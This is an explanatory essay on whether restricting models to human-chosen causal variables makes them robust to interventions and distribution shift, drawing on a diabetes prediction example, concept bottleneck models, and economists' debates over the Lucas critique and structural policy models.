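# Does constraining a model to human-specified causal variables make it more robust to interventions and distribution shift?

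## What it means to constrain a model to human-specified variables

A predictive model estimates an outcome from a set of inputs. Its builders can let it use any pattern in the data, or they can restrict it to variables and relations that people chose beforehand, usually because they believe those variables cause the outcome. The restriction tends to reduce accuracy on data similar to the model's training data. People accept this because they expect causal relations to hold when a policy changes or the model is applied to a new population, while other patterns may not. Economists have debated that expectation since the 1940s. Machine learning researchers later took it up as a question about robustness, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when conditions change.

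For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run a telephone survey that asks more than 400,000 adults a year about illness, habits, income and medical care. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) use a person's other answers to predict whether that person reports a diabetes diagnosis. They train models on White non-Hispanic respondents and test them on everyone else, to imitate medical studies that recruit mostly white participants.

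Sorting inputs into causes and effects takes judgement, even where the medical literature is large. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, a comparison across 16 datasets, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted this dataset's 25 inputs by their relation to diabetes. Only four passed their strict test for a cause, which requires that the input almost certainly affects diabetes and that it is hard to argue diabetes affects the input: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise went into a looser group, "arguably causal", because the influence can run both ways. Insulin therapy can add weight, and a diagnosis gives people a reason to eat better. They judged six inputs anti-causal, meaning that diabetes influences them: high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke and current health insurance. The insurance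 entry is debatable because, although treatment costs push people with diabetes to get covered, people without insurance are also less likely to see a doctor and be diagnosed.

So one model can use all 25 answers, and another only the four that a cautious doctor would call causes.

### Structural, reduced-form and flexible models

A structural model has variables and equations that represent the mechanisms thought to produce the data, such as preferences, costs and expectations. A reduced-form model describes how outcomes vary with observed variables without representing those mechanisms. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, illustrate the difference with a worker who chooses how many hours to work. The structural version has a utility function over consumption and leisure, a budget in which consumption equals earnings plus other income, and a fixed number of hours in the year.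 Solving it gives the reduced form, which expresses hours as a function $h(w, I, X, \varepsilon)$ of the wage $w$, other income $I$, personal characteristics $X$ and an unobserved distaste for work $\varepsilon$.

An economist who only wants to know how hours respond to wages can estimate $h$ directly, without modeling utility, if wages vary for reasons unrelated to workers' tastes. To predict the effect of a new income tax with complicated brackets, the economist may need the utility function itself, because nobody in the data has ever faced such a budget. This approach assumes that the tax leaves people's preferences unchanged. In *The use of structural models in econometrics*, Low and Meghir likewise see the benefit of structural models in analyzing policies that nobody has tried.

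A flexible model is a general-purpose learner, such as a random forest or a neural network, that can use any pattern in its inputs. For diabetes, a flexible model could be many decision trees fitted to all 25 answers. A reduced-form model could regress diagnosis on income and food prices. A structural model would need equations for how people choose food and exercise given prices and income, how weight affects blood sugar, and how patients get diagnosed.

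Economists disagree about what "structural" and "reduced form" mean. Haile (2021), in a set of lecture slides titled *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, insists on the textbook meaning of reduced form, a mapping from outside variables and unobserved shocks to the outcomes that a structural model determines. He calls most current uses of the term wrong or incoherent. He considers a feature of a model structural if it stays fixed under the particular change someone wants to study. Whichever definitions one prefers, a relation that is stable under one change can be useless under another.

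### A cause, an outcome and a symptom

The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a structural causal model as a program for generating a population. Each variable gets its value from a structural equation, an assignment $X_i := f_i(P_i, U_i)$, where $P_i$ are the variable's direct causes (its parents) and $U_i$ is independent random noise. The causal graph represents these equations with an arrow from each parent to its child.

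Take three variables from the survey: former smoking $S$, diabetes $D$ and high blood pressure $H$, with the graph $S \rightarrow D \rightarrow H$. (In reality smoking affects blood pressure too; the toy version leaves that arrow out.) The equations are

$$S := U_1, \qquad D := f(S, U_2), \qquad H := g(D, U_3).$$

Suppose half the population used to smoke, and diabetes affects 20% of former smokers and 10% of the others, so 15% overall. Suppose also that high blood pressure affects 70% of people with diabetes and 30% of people without. Bayes' rule then gives a 29% chance of diabetes for someone with high blood pressure and 7% for someone without. The symptom, high blood pressure, separates people better than the cause, past smoking, which gives 20% and 10%, so an unconstrained model would rely on the symptom.

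Suppose a health service then treats everyone's blood pressure successfully. In the program, this replaces the third line with $H := 0$ and deletes the arrow into $H$. The diabetes rate stays at 15%, but a model trained on blood pressure alone now forecasts 7% for everybody. The smoking model still correctly forecasts 20% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers. If instead nobody had ever smoked ($S := 0$), the diabetes rate would fall to 10%. The smoking model forecasts exactly that rate, while the blood-pressure model forecasts about 14.6%.

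This is the case for causal constraints in miniature, and it depends on the graph being correct.

### Three things people call the constraint

The mildest constraint limits only the model's inputs. A builder gives the four causal answers to the same decision trees as before, and the trees may combine them in any way that fits the data. The builder has to specify that education affects diabetes, but not how. The model loses whatever the other 21 answers could have contributed, and if the list leaves out a real cause, training can't add it back.

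In a different design, introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network first predicts human-named concepts from an input and then predicts the outcome from those concepts. With a doctor's free-text notes as input, the concepts might be "obese", "inactive" and "high blood pressure". People specified all three, but high blood pressure is a symptom. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) stresses that ordinary concept models still learn associations. Its example is a lung cancer model with the concepts "cough" and "smoker", from which a reader could wrongly infer that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer. A model therefore does not gain whatever robustness causes provide just because its concepts have names.

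The strongest constraint fixes the equations that link the variables, as structural economic models do. According to Galiani and Pantano, traditional structural models assume that the economist has the decision-maker's goal right and that the decision-maker succeeds in finding the best choice. A model is misspecified when its variables or equations don't match the process that produces the data, and adding equations creates more chances for a mismatch. However, a structural model can address changes with no precedent in the data. The decision trees could not forecast the effect of a first-ever tax on sugary drinks, since no survey answer records such a tax. A model of how people choose food at different prices could at least produce a forecast.

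Real designs mix these constraints. De Felice and colleagues arrange concepts in a causal graph and predict each one from its parents by a weighted sum, but a neural network sets the weights separately for each case, so the equations aren't fixed. They prove that the resulting model can approximate any function, whatever its graph. The graph therefore does little to restrict how the model fits ordinary data, but it determines which other values change when somebody sets a concept by hand.

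### Interventions and shifts

An intervention is an action in the world that sets a variable or replaces the rule that determines it, such as treating everyone's blood pressure. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, whether or not an intervention caused it.

Distribution shift can be a covariate shift or a mechanism shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the relation of outcome to inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, the survey moves to a state with more former smokers, who have the same risk as former smokers elsewhere. In mechanism shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, as when doctors lower the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes and the same people become more likely to report a diagnosis. (Many papers call this concept shift, which is unrelated to concept bottlenecks.)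 A correct list of causes does not protect a model against the new threshold, because the threshold changes how those causes relate to the outcome.

Gardner and colleagues add a third kind of shift, label shift, which is a change in how common the outcome is. They say that almost all real cases combine the three kinds in unknown proportions. Their diabetes task includes some label shift by design, because diabetes risk is higher in the groups they hold out for testing.

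The categories are hard to tell apart when there is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. In Hardt and Recht's toy population, lack of exercise causes both excess weight and heart disease. Heart disease affects one in six people overall and one in three overweight people, but making everyone overweight would leave the overall rate at one in six. If exercise is not recorded, the higher rate among overweight people makes weight look like a cause of heart disease.

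Suppose a gene not recorded in the survey makes people both heavier and more prone to diabetes, and that 40% of obese carriers have diabetes, compared with 20% of obese non-carriers. If half of the obese people in the training population carry the gene, 30% of obese people there have diabetes. If only a tenth carry it in the new population, the rate is 22%. The relation between obesity and diabetes has changed, even though the gene affects each carrier as before. With fewer carriers, there will also be fewer obese people. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes the general pattern, in which a change in the distribution of a hidden confounder can produce covariate shift and mechanism shift at the same time. Constraining a model to causal inputs assumes a stable relation between those inputs and the outcome, which the observed inputs alone don't have in such data.

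The definitions also fail to cover a new population that includes people heavier than anyone in the training data, because the training data contain no relation for those people that could be compared with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of a shift in $P(Y \mid X)$ does not apply in this case, and proposes a replacement.

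### Changing the patient and correcting the model

The literature also uses "intervention" for a person overriding a value inside a concept bottleneck model, which is better called a concept correction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* calls it test-time intervention. De Felice and colleagues replace predicted concepts with their true values and describe this as a special case of the causal operation that Hardt and Recht write as $H := 0$. That is formally correct within the model's own graph, but the correction doesn't change anything about the actual patient.

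Correcting a model's record of a variable and changing the variable itself can require different responses. Suppose a doctor sees that the model has "high blood pressure: no" for a patient who does have it, and changes the entry to "yes". The correction is new evidence about the patient, so the forecast of diabetes should rise, in the toy numbers from 7% to 29%. If a drug had raised the patient's blood pressure, the entry would also change from "no" to "yes", but the chance of diabetes should stay the same. An ordinary bottleneck that has learned the association will raise its forecast in both cases, which is wrong for the drug. A model in which values pass only from causes to effects will leave its forecast unchanged in both cases, so it will handle the drug correctly but ignore the doctor's evidence. Accuracy gains from concept corrections are therefore weak evidence of robustness to real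 interventions.

### Measuring what the constraint costs and saves

Two error rates carry most of the information. In-domain error is the error on new cases from the training conditions, and out-of-domain error is the error on cases from different conditions. The cost of a constraint is the in-domain error it adds. Its gain is the out-of-domain error it removes, compared with an unconstrained model on the same new cases. Many papers also report the shift gap:

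$$\text{shift gap} = \text{accuracy in the new domain} - \text{accuracy in the training domain}.$$

It is usually negative. For the well-tuned tree model that Gardner and colleagues use as their diabetes baseline, it is −4.48 percentage points.

A gap close to zero looks like robustness and need not be. Here are three diabetes models with invented accuracies, in a setting where 16% of the training population and 17% of the new one have the disease:

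| Model | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 answers | 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| Four causal answers | 86% | 84% | −2 points |
| Always answers "no diabetes" | 84% | 83% | −1 point |

Judged only by the gap in performance between the two populations, the best model is the one that ignores the patient. The causal model has half the full model's gap but performs worse in both populations, by four points in the original and two in the new one. If the full model had dropped to 80% in the new population, the causal model would have been four points worse in the original population and four points better in the new one, and the constraint would have been worth discussing.

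On one of Nastl and Hardt's real-data tasks, predicting deaths in hospital, the model limited to causal inputs had a smaller gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy than the model given all inputs, because it predicted the majority outcome. Gardner and colleagues, also using real data, found that methods designed for robustness tended to shrink this gap by lowering in-domain accuracy, without improving out-of-domain accuracy.

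Some researchers consider a model more robust if its accuracy drops less under a shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, although the second is still more accurate after the shift. They argue that accuracy on the standard test already predicts much of the accuracy on the shifted one, so a method should get credit only for accuracy beyond that prediction. They define effective robustness as $\mathrm{acc}_2 - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$, where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are accuracy before and after the shift and $\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)$ is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ typically reach.

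Relative robustness is the difference in accuracy on shifted data between a model with the method and the same model without it. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, image classifiers trained to withstand tiny malicious changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness, averaged over models of one common architecture, was −8.5 points, so the ordinary models were more accurate on those frames on average.

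## The Lucas critique and the economists' dispute over structure

In the toy diabetes model, a health service replaced one equation and the others stayed as they were. In an economy, one intervention can alter many equations at once, because when a government changes how it sets taxes or interest rates, people who plan ahead also change how they spend, hire and set prices. The best-known statement of this problem is Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticised the large statistical models that economists then used to compare policies. His argument became known as the Lucas critique.

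### The argument

The models Lucas had in mind predict next period's economy from the current one:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ describes the state of the economy, $x_t$ contains policy and other outside forces, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a list of fixed numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, an analyst puts a different path for $x_t$ into the equation and keeps the same $F$ and $\theta$.

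Lucas denies that $\theta$ will stay the same. The equations in $F$ describe decisions by consumers, firms and workers that depend on what they expect to happen. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine has to consider the taxes it will pay on later profits, so its decision rule depends on how it expects taxes to be set. If the government starts setting taxes differently and firms understand this, their expectations change, and so do their decision rules. Lucas therefore replaces the fixed $\theta$ with a function $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ stands for the parameters of the policy rule. To forecast the effect of a new policy rule, an analyst has to either know that function or build the forecast from things the policy rule doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. In the terms used earlier, a new policy rule causes a mechanism shift.

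His investment example shows how large the error could be. A tax credit refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Earlier estimates by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had treated every tax change as permanent. In Lucas's simple model, the extra capital that firms want when the credit switches on is proportional to

$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta),$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital, $\delta$ is the depreciation rate, $p$ is the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, and $q$ is the chance that an absent credit appears next year. For a permanent credit that nobody expected ($p = 1$, $q = 0$) the expression is $r + \delta$, or 0.29 at Lucas's values of 14% and 15%. A credit that is typically absent for five years and then lasts one year ($p = 0$, $q = 0.2$) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, because firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas thought slower adjustment would shrink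 this ratio somewhat. Even so, the standard forecast would have understated the effect of a temporary credit several times over. The critique is sometimes taken to mean that policy does little, and this example points the other way.

Lucas did not dispute the models' short-term forecasts. Forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations and adjusted the intercepts after a run of errors, so $\theta$ could drift without making next quarter's forecasts much less accurate. He concluded that a model's good forecasting record was no evidence that it could be used to compare policies.

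Lucas also saw no way to forecast how people would respond, with existing models or any conceivable future ones, if a government changed policy through a series of unexplained decisions or set out to fool them. The advantage of a structural model therefore depends on people understanding the new rule.

### Inflation at 6 percent

Suppose unemployment $u$ departs from its normal level $u^*$ according to

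$$u - u^* = -0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. When prices rise faster than expected, firms mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own products, and they hire.

In the past, inflation varied around 2% and expectations stayed at 2%. An analyst who has no data on expectations estimates $u - u^* = -0.5(\pi - 2)$, which fits the data well. The government then proposes permanent inflation of 6%. According to the fitted relation, unemployment will fall by two points and stay there. But if people come to expect 6%, inflation no longer exceeds expectations and the true effect on unemployment is zero.

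The answer of zero assumes that expectations adjust fully. If they move only halfway, from 2% to 4%, unemployment falls by one point, so the fitted relation overstates the fall by one point and the structural model understates it by one point. In general, if expectations cover a fraction $a$ of the distance from 2% to 6%, unemployment falls by $2(1-a)$ points. The fitted relation is off by $2a$ points and the structural model by $2(1-a)$, so the structural model does better only if expectations cover more than half the distance. They probably will after ten years, but may not in the first few months.

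A more flexible fitted relation would not have solved the problem. Most econometric models of the time included past inflation, and economists tested whether permanent inflation affected unemployment by adding up the coefficients on current and past inflation. Lucas showed why this test misleads. Suppose 60% of any departure of inflation from its average carried over to the next year, and people knew it. Each extra point of inflation last year would then raise their expectations for this year by 0.6 points, and the fitted relation would have a coefficient of −0.5 on this year's inflation and +0.3 on last year's. The sum is −0.2, which implies that four extra points of inflation would permanently lower unemployment by 0.8 points, although the true long-run effect is still zero. The test fails because the data come only from the old policy, for which the coefficient on last year's inflation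 is correct.

The slope can also change. In Lucas's version, producers see their own price rise and have to guess how much of the rise is general inflation. The share they attribute to demand for their own product is $\tau^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\tau^2$ measures how much individual prices vary relative to each other and $\sigma^2$ measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If both equal 1, the share is a half. If erratic policy then triples $\sigma^2$, the share falls to a quarter, and a surprise of a given size has half its old effect on output.

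### Frisch, Haavelmo, Marschak and Hurwicz

Lucas claimed little originality. He found most of his argument implicit in the work of Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and he credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating his criticisms. The Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had also stated the general problem. In 1938, Frisch used the word "autonomous" for relations that would continue to hold when other relations in the economy changed. Haavelmo explained the idea with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Speed tests on a flat, dry road can give a very accurate relation between the throttle and the car's top speed, which a driver could use. But the relation may fail as soon as some part of the engine changes, and the tests don't show what would happen then.

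In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Marschak asked how much structure a decision needs. In one example, the government taxes a monopolist's product. If the tax has varied in the past, a fitted relation between the tax and the firm's output can be enough to predict the effect of another change; otherwise, the government needs to know something about demand and costs. Beraja's *A Semi-structural Methodology for Policy Counterfactuals* (2022) summarises the principle, now called Marschak's Maxim, that many policy questions require knowing only certain combinations of a model's parameters. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1962 that these must be combinations the policy does not change.

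This makes "structural" a relative term, as in Haile's definition. In the inflation example, a central bank that wants to know the effect of one unexpected point of inflation this quarter needs only the slope of −0.5, which the fitted relation already supplies. To know the effect of permanent 6% inflation, it also needs to know how expectations respond. Neither question requires a full account of household tastes.

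### Objections to structure

Christopher Sims accepted that relations fitted under one policy might fail under another, but he doubted that the structural models of the day were any better. These models distinguished causes by leaving variables out of equations. A modeller might assume, for example, that some variable affects the demand for a good but not its supply. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), Sims called many such restrictions "incredible", because modellers adopted them to make estimation possible, without good reason to believe them. Expectations made the restrictions even harder to justify, since anything that helps people predict the future may influence what they do now, and so few variables can safely be left out. Sims proposed vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each variable from past values of all the variables.

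Interpreting a VAR causally requires assumptions. Its forecast errors mix many influences, so identifying one component as a "policy shock" takes further information. Bormetti and Corsi (2022), in *A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters*, list the usual options: restrictions on short-run or long-run effects or on their signs, outside instruments, or statistical features of the errors. A VAR needs fewer such assumptions than a large structural model, but its causal interpretation still depends on their being correct.

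Sims's second objection, made in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), was that policymakers rarely change regimes. A central bank usually moves interest rates in ways the public has seen before, and people's expectations already allow for such moves, so historical relations can forecast the effects of those moves.

Lucas had considered and rejected a weaker form of this defence, in which behaviour changes so slowly that forecasts for the next few quarters remain roughly right. An openly temporary income tax surcharge, for instance, would immediately raise the share of after-tax income that people spend, because they would try to keep their consumption steady. Even slow changes are still consequences of a policy. Lucas's reply does not refute Sims's stronger version if the policy really is familiar, which depends partly on the size of the proposed change. Kitagawa and Martinalli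 (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculate what interest rates the Federal Reserve should have chosen in 2006 and 2007 if it had moved them through unannounced surprises. Their preferred path required large surprises for several consecutive quarters, which they acknowledge makes it less credible that the public would have kept being surprised.

The supposedly deep parameters may also change with policy. Many structural macroeconomic models assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices each quarter. That share is convenient to estimate, but firms would surely change prices more often at 60% inflation than at 2%. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let such parameters drift over time in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2008) and found that movements in the pricing parameters were correlated with inflation. A modeller can instead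 model firms' decisions to change prices, which removes one parameter that policy might move but adds equations that might be misspecified.

Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon with showing that Lucas's critique also applies to his own strategy. A structural modeller typically estimates people's behaviour as if they thought the current policy would last forever, and then simulates a change. But people who understand politics would have given the change some chance of happening all along, and their past behaviour would already reflect that. In the inflation example, if people had always thought that 6% inflation was possible, their past expectations would not have stayed at exactly 2%. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* (2021) shows that assuming people expect the current policy to last can make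 estimates too low, too high or even of the wrong sign, and illustrates the bias by fitting a corporate finance model to the US tax cut of 2017.

Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* that Lucas and his allies overstated their case and so delayed the use of engineering control methods in economic policy. They attribute to Lucas the claim that nobody can estimate the effects of a policy that responds to the economy. But Lucas makes a milder claim in his paper, that forecasting with $\theta(\lambda)$ is more demanding but "entirely operational", provided that the policy is a rule people understand. Their complaint seems fairer as a description of how other economists used the critique.

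### The credibility revolution

In microeconomics the dispute took a different form. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, show how long it has lasted by citing the titles of influential books, from Tjalling Koopmans's *Measurement Without Theory* (1947) to Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2009). In 2010, Angrist and Pischke argued in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* that better research designs had made empirical work more trustworthy: randomised trials, lotteries, and policy changes that affect some people but not others who are otherwise similar. Such comparisons need few assumptions about tastes or costs. To learn what mergers do to prices, for example, Angrist and Pischke would rather study past mergers than simulate a new one.

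James Heckman replied in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (2010) that this works best for estimating how an existing policy affected the people who experienced it. Forecasting the policy's effects somewhere else requires more assumptions, and forecasting the effects of an untried policy requires still more. He also used Marschak's Maxim to argue that economists can often answer these harder questions without a complete structural model.

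Michael Keane went further in *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics* (2010), arguing that all empirical work depends on prior assumptions and that these assumptions are merely explicit in structural models. One well-known study he criticized used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affects earnings. The lottery numbers were random, but they could isolate the effect of service only if they affected earnings through service alone, and employers might have invested less in training men whose numbers made them likely to be drafted.

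The inflation example shows where the two sides are arguing about different questions. A perfect natural experiment would correctly find that the causal effect of surprise inflation on unemployment is −0.5. But using that estimate to forecast unemployment under permanent inflation of 6% would still give an answer two points out if expectations adjusted fully. Research design can establish what a past change did, but neither it nor a structural model that merely fits past data can establish that the next change will resemble it. The most direct check is hold-out validation, which some microeconomists have carried out.

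### Looking for the critique in macroeconomic data

If the critique matters in practice, fitted relations should break down when policy changes. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Neil Ericsson and John Irons, 1995) reviews the large literature that cites Lucas and reports virtually no demonstration that the critique applied to an actual case. The tests it relies on compare an equation for policy with an equation for behaviour, such as the demand for money. If the policy coefficients changed over the years but the behavioural ones did not, people apparently did not respond to the policy rule in the way Lucas described.

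Jesper Lindé's *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) questioned whether such tests could have detected a response. Lindé simulated data from an economic model in which people respond to changes in monetary policy, so the critique held by construction. The fitted coefficients changed enough to matter, but with samples of realistic length the standard test often failed to detect the changes. The null results that Ericsson and Irons collected are therefore much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

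Glenn Rudebusch offered another explanation in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005). Estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour suggested that it had changed over recent decades, but tests of VARs often found no break. He showed that both findings can be true, because in plausible models with forward-looking behaviour, policy shifts of the size the United States had seen change the fitted relations only a little. Similarly, in the inflation example, if average inflation moves from 2% to 2.5% and expectations follow fully, the old relation is wrong by a quarter of a point of unemployment, which would be hard to detect in noisy data.

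Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found evidence less favourable to structural models when they tested, in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003), whether models held up across changes in US monetary policy. Some of the forward-looking models, which economists had built partly to survive such changes, were less stable than backward-looking models that fitted the data better. The backward-looking models were in principle open to the Lucas critique, but over this range of policies the misspecification of the forward-looking models caused more instability.

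More recent work by Bormetti and Corsi does find drifting coefficients in monthly US data on inflation, economic activity and interest rates. They read Lucas's last section as an invitation to estimate $\theta(\lambda)$ directly, without modelling each person's decisions, and they let the coefficients of a VAR respond to past shocks. Lucas would predict the drift, but drift alone doesn't show that policy caused it, because, as he noted, technological change would also make parameters drift. A response function estimated from past shocks also may not extend to a policy unlike any in the sample.

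Together, these studies suggest that the fitted relations held up fairly well under the policy changes the United States has had. They provide much less evidence about whether the relations would hold under a proposal like permanent 6% inflation.

### What structure costs in forecasting

The main structural models in this field are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of the whole economy from the decisions of households and firms under random shocks. Although they impose far more restrictions than a VAR, they generally forecast no worse under familiar conditions.

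The best-known example is Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters's *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (2007). Its model of seven US variables compared well with VARs on data outside the estimation sample, including VARs with Bayesian priors that restrain the coefficients. One reason is the shortage of data. A VAR with seven variables and four quarterly lags has 203 coefficients, counting the intercepts, and the whole period since the Second World War had supplied only a little over 200 quarters of data when they wrote. With so little data, even somewhat wrong restrictions can reduce forecast error by stopping the model from fitting noise.

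Refet Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Barbara Rossi found a more mixed result in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (2013). They gave the Smets and Wouters model only the data available to forecasters at the time. Simple autoregressions, which use only a variable's own past, tended to forecast output growth best at short horizons, and the DSGE model tended to do best at long ones. The pattern was reversed for inflation. The ranking also changed over the years.

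Rochelle Edge and Gürkaynak, in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), found that a DSGE model forecast US inflation and growth about as well as a VAR and the Federal Reserve's own staff, but that none of them forecast well. Their sample came from the calm years before the 2008 crisis. A central bank that successfully stabilises inflation removes most of its predictable movement, so even a good model has little left to forecast. Macroeconomists lost little accuracy by imposing structure in familiar conditions, but these comparisons did not test whether structure preserves accuracy after a change of policy.

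### New policy rules from old policy shocks

Wolf's 2026 lecture slides, *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, describe two traditional ways to evaluate a new policy rule. An economist can build a complete structural model and change the rule inside it. Alternatively, an economist can use evidence on policy shocks, meaning past departures from the central bank's usual behaviour. The second method seems subject to the Lucas critique, since a one-off departure isn't a new rule.

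McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that under certain conditions it can nevertheless give the right answer. Suppose monetary policy affects people's decisions only through current interest rates and the rates they expect later. Then people respond the same way to a given path of rates whether it comes from a new rule or from announced departures from the old one. An economist can therefore look for a combination of departures, all announced at the start, that makes current and expected interest rates follow the new rule. The economy responds to that combination as it would to the new rule.

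In symbols, let $x$ and $z$ be the paths of the economy and the interest rate after some shock under the old rule. Let the matrices $\Theta_x$ and $\Theta_z$ contain their estimated responses to policy shocks at every horizon, and write the new rule as $\tilde{A}_x x + \tilde{A}_z z = 0$. The economist solves

$$\tilde{A}_x\,(x + \Theta_x \nu) + \tilde{A}_z\,(z + \Theta_z \nu) = 0$$

for the policy shocks $\nu$. The forecast under the new rule is $x + \Theta_x \nu$. The calculation doesn't use any parameter of tastes or technology.

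*Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression* (Fujiwara and Pagan, 2024) gives a small example in which an oil price shock raises inflation for two periods. Under the old rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation. Under the new rule, it holds the rate steady. Two policy shocks are available, a surprise cut now and a cut announced now for the next period. The table gives their effects, in points, at the sizes needed to keep the rate steady.

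| | Rate now | Rate next period | Inflation now | Inflation next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +0.77 | +0.52 | +0.70 | +0.48 |
| Surprise cut | −1.04 | 0 | +1.04 | 0 |
| Announced cut | +0.27 | −0.52 | +0.25 | +0.52 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | +1.99 | +1.00 |

The announced cut raises today's rate because it raises today's inflation, to which the old rule responds. The inflation totals match those from the full structural model under the new rule. An older method, by Sims and Tao Zha, uses a new surprise cut in each period. In this example it also holds the rate at zero, but it puts today's inflation at 1.47 instead of 1.99 because people do not know in the first period that the bank will hold the rate in the second. This error of about half a point is the kind described in the Lucas critique.

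The proof requires that the economy respond linearly, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect, and that policy affect people only through the path of the interest rate. The second condition fails if people treat the central bank's decisions as clues to what it knows about the economy. Because of the linearity requirement, McKay and Wolf consider their method better suited to comparing responses to booms and slumps than to evaluating changes in the inflation target. The method is therefore poorly suited to the standard illustration of the critique, a permanent move from 2% to 6% inflation.

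The data requirements are also heavy, since an economist in principle needs a separate policy shock for every future period. McKay and Wolf had two estimated series of shocks, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, and they chose the combination that came closest to each new rule. They considered five rules for how a central bank responds to an investment shock. The approximation was close for four, including a target for total spending, and poor for the fifth, a fixed interest rate. A close approximation means that the available shocks could reproduce the rule, but it isn't hold-out validation, because the exercise doesn't compare a forecast with the results of an actual change in the rule.

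Fujiwara and Pagan doubt that economists can recover the necessary shocks. Their example has three shocks but only two observed variables, inflation and the interest rate. No statistical method can extract three series from two without more information. Outside data on policy surprises could help, but only under assumptions they find questionable. They also find it plausible that monetary policy works partly through channels other than the interest rate, which the proof rules out.

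Beraja uses less evidence on policy shocks and places more restrictions on the equations. He compares a standard model of output, inflation and interest rates with one in which firms borrow to pay for labour and materials, so interest rates directly affect their costs. With suitable parameters, the two models fit data from the old policy equally well, so economists could not tell which is right from any amount of that data. Under the old rule, both give the same response of output to a demand shock, 1.70. Under a new rule that no longer reacts to output, the response of output is 5.32 in the first model and 5.72 in the second, and the response of inflation is 5.86 in the first and 5.36 in the second.

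He proves how much outside knowledge would settle the matter. With three variables, each equation describing private behaviour has 12 unknown coefficients, and the data supply six conditions. The economist has to add six more, such as the assumption that interest rates do not enter the equation for inflation. Models that share these equations give the same forecasts, whatever they assume about households and firms. This result makes Marschak's point exact. Sims's question about incredible restrictions also applies to each of the six added assumptions.

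Later work clarifies when the simpler methods are good enough. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, shows that VARs, linear structural models and simple regressions at each horizon predict the same effects of a temporary change in interest rates if they have the same responses to shocks and people's behaviour depends on policy only through the expected path of rates. He considers repeated surprises most credible for short and moderate changes. In one application, he moves the start of the Federal Reserve's post-pandemic rate increases from February 2022 to November 2021 and finds lower inflation and a deeper fall in output.

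Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, ask where structure is still necessary. Most of the available evidence gives estimates of the effects of short-lived changes in interest rates. They keep those estimates and use structural models only to extend them to changes that are persistent or far in the future. The extension made little difference when they asked whether better policy could have reduced the ups and downs of the post-war economy, or how the recession after 2008 would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero.

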